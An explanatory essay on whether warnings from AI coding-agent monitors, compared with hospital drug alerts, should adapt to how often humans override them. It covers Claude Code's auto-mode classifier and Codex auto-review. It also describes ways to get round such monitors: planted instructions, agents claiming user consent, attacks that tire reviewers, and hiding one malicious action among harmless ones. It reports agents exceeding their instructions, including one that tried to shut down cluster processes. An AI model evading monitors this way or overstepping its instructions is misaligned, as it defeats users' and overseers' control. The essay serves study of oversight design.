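# Should AI safety monitors adapt to how often humans override them?

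## The question, and the case for adapting

To write software, AI coding agents edit files, run commands and fetch things from the network on a developer's computer. Some of these actions can do damage, such as deleting work or sending a password to an outside server, so many agents ask the developer for permission before acting. A developer who has already approved forty-nine requests in a session might get a fiftieth, to run the project's test suite, and approve that too.

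Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets developers approve a command and choose not to be asked again about similar ones. The program then saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. Here the developer decides to stop the prompts, but software could also stop asking on its own after recording fifty approvals. Hospitals have debated much the same idea for decades, because doctors override most of the warnings their prescribing software shows them.

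Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the developer. Prompts asking the developer to approve each action are now kept for Manual mode. Somebody still has to decide which actions deserve a warning, and whether that decision should take people's past answers into account.

### How a monitor produces a warning

A monitor is a person, rule or model that checks an AI system's actions and can warn about them or block them. The simplest kind is a rule, such as asking a person before running any command that publishes code. Others score actions for risk. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a guard for coding agents that scores risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run at once. The others go to a person, who sees a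 message and responds. An override means going ahead despite the warning, which includes approving a permission prompt. The override rate is the share of displayed warnings that people override.

A monitor makes a miss when it lets a dangerous action through without a warning, and a false alarm when it warns about a harmless one. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain how these errors trade off using the standard account, signal detection theory. The monitor scores each action on the evidence that it is dangerous, and warns when the score passes a threshold. The scores of safe and dangerous actions overlap, so the threshold produces both kinds of error. Suppose safe actions score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 50 then misses 16% of the dangerous actions and flags 16% of the safe ones. At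 a threshold of 60, false alarms fall to about 2% but misses rise to 50%. At 40, misses fall to about 2% but false alarms rise to 50%. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a more accurate monitor, one whose scores for the two groups lie further apart.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a working monitor. The monitor's fast first filter, told to err toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a sample of only 52 real cases. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examined whatever the first had flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

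Suppose, for illustration, that ten of every 1,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the first filter alone would produce about 84 false alarms and nine true ones, while both stages together would produce four false alarms and eight true ones. Because dangerous actions are rare, even a reviewer with perfect judgement would override nine in ten of the first filter's warnings.

### The hospital version

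When a doctor orders a medicine on a hospital computer, the software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of known dangers. It may find that the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, that the record lists an allergy to it, or that the dose is too high. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a pop-up window appears in real time when a doctor orders a dangerous pair of drugs, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

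Such a warning is interruptive if it stops the doctor's work until the doctor responds. A passive warning only appears on the screen. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes one example, text that an emergency department's system places inside the order form. A hard stop is a warning that the doctor cannot override. Doctors can override most hospital warnings, often with a reason attached. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

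In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs (2009) recalls that as early as 2003, when she led the ordering system project at the Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands, doctors complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. The usual name for this is alert fatigue, the loss of attention to warnings that comes from receiving too many, or too many useless ones.

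### What "adapt" can mean

An adaptive monitor changes what it shows, and how, based on people's past responses, while a fixed one shows the same warning in the same way however often people override it. A monitor can adapt in several quite different ways, and people who favour one may well oppose another.

- Suppression: the system no longer shows a warning that it would otherwise have shown.
- A move to a lower tier, meaning a severity level at which the warning interrupts less. Van der Sijs suggests this for doctors who handle an alert well: it stops interrupting them but stays in view.
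- Escalation, which makes a warning more forceful or sends it to a different or more senior reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the human back in.
- A new threshold. This touches every action whose score lies near the line, whatever its type. For bedside alarms it also costs time, since a higher threshold means that staff learn later of a patient's decline, as *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* points out.
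- A handover to another reviewer, to spare the first. Van der Sijs would let a pharmacist check some low-urgency alerts once a day, and send alerts about giving the drug to nurses. The doctor no longer sees the warning, but the hospital still acts on it.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a working coding agent that combines several of these, using a small statistical model to decide when to check in with its developer. The model weighs 13 properties of a proposed action, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. It adjusts its weights after every decision. Actions that score well run silently and appear only in the end-of-session summary. Those in a middle band run with a one-line notice, and only the lowest-scoring ones stop the work. Five approvals on a minor file lower the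 bar for that file in later sessions, and three denials on a more sensitive file raise it. The developer can also set absolute rules that no number of approvals will loosen, such as never writing to the folder that configures the live product.

Hedwig adapts automatically for one developer in one repository. A hospital can instead ask a committee to review the override data and decide for everybody. Van der Sijs showed doctors and pharmacists at her hospital 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts and asked which ones the hospital could safely turn off for everyone. A hospital can also hide some alerts only from certain specialists. For example, it can hide warnings about combining ciclosporin with other kidney-damaging drugs from kidney specialists, who presumably already know the risk. A committee can read the reasons behind the overrides before it acts, while software that updates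 after every click can use only the features its designers gave it. But a committee's mistake applies to every patient in the hospital.

### Three premises

The case for adapting to overrides needs three premises. The first is that a warning people nearly always override is nearly worthless. The second is that removing it makes people attend to the remaining warnings. The third is that little is lost by removing it, because somebody would notice a larger loss.

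One argument for adapting is that a warning does good only if it changes what someone does. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so at most 3% of the prompts stopped anything, though all of them took time. Override rates are often similar in hospitals, and PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, holds that most ordering alerts are so inconsequential that clinicians should ignore them. Some researchers have proposed capping the override rate at 40%, though van der Sijs observes that they gave no reason for the number.

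The safety gain comes from the second premise. PSNet describes clinicians who, after many meaningless alerts, ignore the critical ones too. It also cites aircraft cockpits, where designers keep minor alerts to a minimum so that pilots stay aware of the situation. In Anthropic's own test, people caught fewer planted dangerous commands once they had answered fifty prompts. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a floor of 20%. When the guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of actions, only 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the guard approved some of them without asking. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers, so the simulation shows that fewer warnings can be safer in principle,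 and whether they are safer in practice remains untested there.

Defenders can support the third premise with evidence that harm seldom follows an override. In the studies that van der Sijs reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Other safeguards can also catch or reverse a mistake after an override. A pharmacist may catch a bad order. Because a developer can often undo an agent's edit, Anthropic lets auto mode change files inside the project without a check. For the same reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends checkpoints and rollback, so that developers need not catch every problem beforehand.

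Suppose a type of warning appears *n* times, a share *p* of those cases are dangerous, people heed the warning in a share *h* of the dangerous cases, and each dangerous action that goes ahead does harm *L*. Suppressing the warning then adds roughly *n* × *p* × *h* × *L* of harm. Let *G* be the harm that people prevent by reading the remaining warnings more carefully. On safety grounds, suppression is worthwhile when *G* is larger than the added harm. An override rate of 97% shows only that *p* × *h* is at most 3%. It doesn't establish *G* or *L*, and one of the thirty prompts that people declined out of a thousand may have been the deletion of a customer database. The second and third premises therefore need other evidence.

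### The case against

Opponents first question what an override shows about a person's wishes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver, stopped reading. The researchers concluded that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a monitor should not take them alone as evidence that the person wants the same answer in future.

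If they are right, the first two premises conflict. The second says that people override warnings without reading them, while the first treats those same overrides as evidence of whether the warnings are good. A monitor that adapts to a tired person's overrides could remove the warnings that the person was too tired to read. Defenders answer that an unread warning protects nobody, even if it was sound. Opponents reply that a sound warning nobody reads should be presented better or shown to someone less tired.

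A warning can also work despite being overridden. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs despite an alert and writes "will monitor" may have ordered a blood test because of the alert, but the log still records an override.

Past approval is also an unreliable guide to present consent. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its auto-mode classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) raises a related objection to "always allow" buttons, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

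The third premise runs into a lack of evidence. Once a monitor stops showing a warning, people can no longer respond to it, so they can't later refuse an action and so reveal that dropping the warning might have been a mistake. The dangerous action runs, and someone has to trace the damage back to a warning that never appeared. PSNet reports that makers of hospital software have been slow to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is then harmed.

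Attackers could exploit either a monitor that adapts or one that warns too often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers out. An attacker who knew that a few approvals make a monitor less strict could also send a few harmless requests first. In Turan's simulation, however, the guard that warned more often did worse. When an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, the guard that queried 88% of routine actions let it through 40% of the time, while the guard that queried 26% never did.

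Both sides of this dispute can oppose fifty prompts a session, because there are ways to cut the number of warnings without using anyone's override history. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes matching permissions to risk, so that low-risk actions run without approval, riskier ones need it, and some are never allowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to reach a human. But risk is a matter of judgement. Turan had a language model play three reviewers of differing caution, and on 125 hard cases their agreement about which actions were risky was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

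## How people respond to warnings about AI agents

Claude Code is the best-documented case of how people respond to an AI agent's warnings, because Anthropic has published both usage figures and an experiment. In Manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation describes the action as "Run the test suite", shows the command `npm test` and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands starting with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

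### Users who switch off their own warnings

A user who picks "don't ask again" has personally turned off the warning. Anthropic offers this option only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow, and permission to edit files lapses at the end of the session. But users can write allow-rules by hand in a settings file, where an asterisk stands for any text. A rule for `npm test` permits one command, while a rule for `python *` permits every Python program, including one that deletes the user's files or posts them online. Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts and checks, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access.

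According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which it considers essentially equivalent. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

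OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approvals switched off.

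These figures support a good argument for adaptive monitors. People who get too many useless warnings can switch off the whole category, including warnings about dangerous cases. A monitor that dropped the prompt for `npm test` after fifty approvals would give up far less protection than a developer who gets tired of approving one script and allows all of Python.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but showed only the command, so the user could not tell what it would do to the files (some reports fall in both groups). For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they don't include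 the times it went well.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to bypass mode. Each action the agent proposes passes through a fixed series of checks, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. The program applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow-rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside broad allow-rules, such as those for all shell commands or all Python programs, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.
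2. Most read-only actions, and edits to files in the project folder, run without further review. A short list of protected files, including the agent's own configuration, doesn't get this treatment.
3. Everything else goes to the second model, the classifier. It reads the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read.
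4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't get an action approved by, for instance, claiming that the user had already agreed. It also withholds web pages and files because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

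By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data to outside servers, deploying to a live product, deleting data in bulk from cloud storage, and disabling security tests. It allows the agent to install software packages the project already lists and to send ordinary changes to the project's own repository.

Users can clear most of these blocks by asking specifically for the blocked action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "clean up the repo" does not. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. No user request can clear a hard deny inside auto mode. The built-in hard deny covers sending code or secrets somewhere external, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic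 warns that a user who writes a new hard-deny list without including the defaults discards the built-in rule. Companies that want a firmer block can set a deny rule centrally, which takes effect before the classifier checks the action.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and prompts the user. It resumes if the user approves the action that triggered the prompt. Users can't change either limit. In March, if a script reached a limit while running with nobody present, Anthropic's program ended the whole run. The current program refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

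Auto mode replaces the person who reads the warning with a model, so it belongs under handover to another reviewer in the earlier list. It does not learn from repeated approvals that a warning is unneeded. The model checks the hundredth upload to an outside server the same way as the first, unless it misreads an earlier approval as consent to something new. Anthropic made the change partly because of users' 97% approval rate, but a good result for auto mode is evidence for using a better reviewer, and little evidence on whether a monitor should stop warning about things people usually approve.

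Two smaller features respond to what happens in a session, though neither counts approvals. One of them applies when the classifier has blocked several actions, possibly by mistake, and the user has never described the surrounding systems. Claude Code then offers to fill in the missing information by drafting a list of trusted repositories and servers. It bases the draft on the project's files and on the hosts and commands in recent sessions, and the user accepts or rejects it.

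The other feature handles commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, Claude Code shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing them and refuses all further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. Most proposals for suppressing warnings would instead let the action through.

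### The test with 1,053 people

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

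The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands one side caught and the other did not, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Having them review every command as well would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have brought back all the prompts that auto mode is meant to remove.

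Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After fifty or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop could well be alert fatigue, but the testers who got through fifty prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

Even testers who had answered few prompts so far missed five in six dangerous commands. If every tester had done as well as this early group, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the misses. The rest might come from habits that testers brought with them or from not recognising the danger, and sending fewer prompts would not obviously fix either.

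People describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had grown less careful over time.

The 13.6% is a shaky estimate of what developers catch at work. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have approved commands more freely than a developer with a live database would. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The comparison between the testers and the classifier is more reliable because both judged the same commands, although Anthropic was testing its own product and chose clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode did somewhat worse on real cases,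 where it missed 17%.

A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Auto mode's false alarm rate was 0.4%, so it doesn't seem to have achieved its higher catch rate by refusing indiscriminately.

People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions in areas such as email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked roughly 60% of the overreach,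 the automated reviewer 54%, and the rule-setters 40%.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught 60% and Anthropic's testers caught 14%. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them, so refusing was a normal part of the task. In a coding session, someone may approve dozens of harmless commands before a bad one appears.

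Members of Yan's third group answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved more of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful, but the groups differed in other ways too, so it doesn't prove that cutting prompts fails.

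### Approval rates and harm in real use

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans and click through prompts, which is probably part of the explanation. But users can also reject a plan in order to revise it. The button reads "No, keep planning", and a user who presses it tells the agent what to change. People may reject a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way, while there is little to discuss about running the tests. Still, the 39% rejection rate shows that the same users will push back when a decision interests them.

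Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, deleting rows from a live product's database scores 7. Harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

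That is encouraging for auto mode, but flagged sessions are not a random sample of all sessions. The percentages describe how bad the flagged sessions were and don't measure how often either mode leads to harm. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even though no one was safer.

Some users also choose manual review because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends personal review for such high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore contain more work that can go badly wrong, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

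Deliberate attacks give better evidence of the classifier's weak spots. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against those that had succeeded. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did adapt this monitor in response to experience, but it used known dangers that the monitor had missed, and approvals never provide such examples.

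### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's Codex handles approval in much the same way but relies more on a sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch. By default, Codex can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands inside the sandbox without asking. Actions that cross the sandbox boundary need approval, and in auto-review a separate agent gives or refuses it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

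Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the other three actions reached a person. Most of the reduction in interruptions came from the sandbox, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement or a record of past approvals.

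In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also refused 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

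OpenAI's measure of false alarms has a weakness that matters for any adaptive monitor. The company tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and counted its 99.1% approval rate as a sign of usability. But Trębacz and colleagues give as one reason for building auto-review that tired or inexpert users approve commands without understanding them. Some of the approvals used in the test must therefore have been mistakes, and a reviewer would score worse for refusing those requests.

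### What experienced users do instead

In early 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users did so in more than 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

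The two trends are consistent, because people who switch off approval prompts can no longer object at each step and have to interrupt the agent instead. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may just have been changing the setting to suit their preferences. Also, people who had a bad experience with the agent likely left before their 750th session.

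After a monitor stops warning people about an action, they can still object by interrupting the agent. The monitor could treat an interruption as a sign that it had dropped the warning too soon. But this works only if the person is watching and the action is slow enough to stop. A developer can halt an agent halfway through rewriting the wrong file, but a password uploads too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

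People now see far fewer prompts than when most of these data were collected. In late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Manual mode is still the default for scripts and for organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The 97% approval rate was measured when Manual mode was the default. Anyone who measures the rate next year will be measuring people who chose to see the prompts, or whose employers chose it for them, so a lower rate would not be evidence that users in general had become more attentive.

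### Where the hospital comparison holds, and where it fails

Doctors and developers both get warnings in the middle of skilled work, and both approve nearly everything. What hospitals have learned about how clicking through warnings becomes automatic should therefore apply fairly well to developers, but their findings about the meaning and consequences of an override apply less well.

A doctor who overrides a drug alert is standing by her own decision about a patient she has usually examined, and she may well know more than the software. A developer who approves a prompt is accepting a command that an agent wrote and that the developer might never have thought of typing. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of those they interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. Many users are not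 developers. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. On average, an approved prompt therefore probably reflects less expert judgement than an overridden drug alert, so a monitor can learn less from it.

Agents also work faster and produce more to review. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions at once and had left an agent working from ten in the evening until five in the morning. A doctor writes each drug order herself, and a pharmacist and a nurse often see it before it reaches the patient, whereas an agent's command takes effect as soon as it runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists, as one danger of groups of agents, that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. Hospital programmes that cut alerts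 by half or more may leave few enough for a person to read, but the same cut could still leave hundreds of alerts from agents.

A false alarm does less harm, however, if it stops only the agent. A needless hard stop wastes a doctor's time and may delay her patient's treatment. An agent usually tries another route within the same session, and according to Anthropic it typically needs a single retry. Monitors for agents can therefore reasonably block more than hospital software can, so long as they don't call a person each time.

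Another difference is that a developer can often undo an agent's edit, whereas a hospital can't take back a dose, though it can sometimes treat the effects. Designers can often tell in advance which agent actions a person could undo. Claude Code's classifier, for example, checks whether a project contains unsaved work before it evaluates a command that would discard that work. Suppressing warnings about reversible actions is much safer than suppressing warnings about published secrets or deleted customer records.

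Finally, a doctor who overrides a warning puts a patient at risk, while a developer often risks only their own files, and people may reasonably accept more risk for themselves than for a patient. But this difference shrinks as agents gain access to shared systems. In one incident that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic, the agent had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Some users already distinguish between risks to themselves and risks to others. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, he goes back to approving each review before it goes out. A monitor that learned only from how often he approves actions couldn't identify his reason for treating the two tasks differently.

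## What an override rate does and does not measure

The first premise in the case for adapting is that a warning people nearly always override is nearly worthless. Hospitals are a good place to test this because patient charts show what the doctor knew and what happened to the patient. Researchers can review a chart months after an override and judge whether the doctor should have heeded the alert.

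### Overrides, appropriate overrides and false alarms

A false alarm is a fault in the warning. Independent reviewers judge whether an override was appropriate by checking what the doctor did against set criteria. Doctors are right to override false alarms, but they can also be right to override correct warnings.

For example, a doctor prescribes verapamil to a patient who already takes digoxin, a heart medicine that becomes toxic if its level in the blood rises a little too far. Verapamil raises that level, so an alert appears. The alert is correct, but the doctor still wants the patient on both drugs, so she overrides it and orders a digoxin blood test for the following week. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) counts a digoxin test within two weeks as proper monitoring, so reviewers using its criteria would call this override appropriate.

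Following a warning can also be a mistake. Park, Chae and colleagues (*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, 2022) reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and found eight cases in which a doctor had wrongly followed an irrelevant alert.

Park and colleagues also found that the hospital's log undercounted overrides. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, because the doctor had changed or dropped the order. But many doctors then placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting those cases brought the number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides.

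### One number, three unknowns

Let *p* again be the share of warnings that are about a real danger. The other 1 − *p* are false alarms. People override a false alarm with probability *f* and a true warning with probability *m*. Overridden false alarms then make up (1 − *p*) × *f* of all warnings, and overridden true ones make up *p* × *m*, so

override rate = (1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *m*

In an invented example, 2% of type A warnings and 30% of type B warnings are about real dangers. People override 97% of the false warnings of both types, but they override 10% of the true warnings in type A and 91% in type B.

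| Per 1,000 warnings | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 20 | 300 |
| False alarms that people override | 951 | 679 |
| Real dangers that people override | 2 | 273 |
| Real dangers that people heed | 18 | 27 |
| Override rate | 95.3% | 95.2% |

A monitor that used only override rates would treat the two types alike. But with type A, people stop nine in ten dangers, and the share of warnings that are real dangers they let through is just 0.2%. With type B, that share is 27%.

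Defenders of suppression can fairly point out that type A warnings stop 18 dangers per thousand and type B warnings stop 27, so dropping either type loses roughly as much. But if the monitor keeps the warnings, a clearer message or a less hurried reviewer could stop up to 273 more dangers per thousand type B warnings, and only two more per thousand type A warnings.

The override rate in the log is not enough to solve for the equation's three unknowns. If people override 95% of warnings, the correct warnings they override could make up anywhere from none to 95% of all warnings. The high approval rate in Claude Code leaves similar uncertainty. Estimating *p* and *m* requires checking which warnings were right, including the ones people heeded. Even then, *m* doesn't distinguish the doctor who ordered the digoxin test from the doctor who did nothing.

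Park and colleagues checked both kinds, so their data give rough estimates of all three quantities. Of the 382 alerts, 28 were relevant to the patient, so *p* was about 7%. Doctors distinguished relevant from irrelevant alerts to some extent, overriding 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96%).

These estimates are shaky because they rest on only 28 relevant alerts. The researchers also chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, then sampled similar numbers of logged overrides and non-overrides, so the override rate of 93% doesn't describe the department as a whole. For anyone designing an adaptive monitor, the most useful result is probably that 7% of the logged overrides and 7.7% of the logged non-overrides concerned relevant alerts before the researchers corrected the log. In this sample, the uncorrected log entry gave almost no information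 about whether an alert was relevant.

### What reviewers find when they check

Poly and colleagues gathered 23 hospital and clinic studies published up to 2019. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For alerts about drug interactions alone, that share was between 0% and 95%.

One of those studies, from intensive care, resembles the invented example. Doctors overrode 96.8% of dose alerts and 97.1% of kidney alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may be wrong for someone with poor kidney function. Reviewers agreed with 87.5% of the kidney overrides they examined but 43.9% of the dose overrides, though they examined only about forty dose overrides.

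*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest differences between alert types. It covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where about 60% of all overrides were appropriate. The share was 98% for alerts that a patient was already receiving the same or a similar drug, 26.4% for alerts recommending a different medication because of the patient's age, and 2.2% for alerts recommending one because of the patient's kidney function.

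Ranking the alerts at this hospital by override rate would have misled anyone deciding which to drop. In the figures Poly and colleagues collected, doctors overrode 68.2% of interaction alerts and 51.9% of duplicate-drug alerts. A monitor that suppressed the most-overridden type first would have started with interaction alerts, but reviewers agreed with only 62% of those overrides, compared with 98% of the duplicate-drug overrides.

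The gap between the kidney figures, 2.2% in one study and 87.5% in the other, is easier to understand given what the alerts were about. In the intensive-care study, roughly half of the kidney overrides involved potassium or magnesium, which the hospital's new commercial software flagged and its old system had not. Reviewers thought most of those alerts were trivial. What counts as a "kidney alert" depends on the software, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's list of alerts to drop, and may not be able to keep its own list after changing software.

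Of two further studies, the one with the higher override rate found better decisions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% of the 289 overrides they checked to be appropriate. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The reviews applied different tests, since a pharmacist may let a doubtful order pass if it isn't worth a phone call, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

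*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives the newest pooled estimate. The review includes 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimates that doctors override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Among the studies that judged whether overrides were appropriate, the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a high override rate does not show how many of the overrides were mistaken.

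Researchers have mostly measured how often people override alerts, which is easier to measure than whether the overrides were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Ten reported override rates, while three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

### Harm after inappropriate overrides

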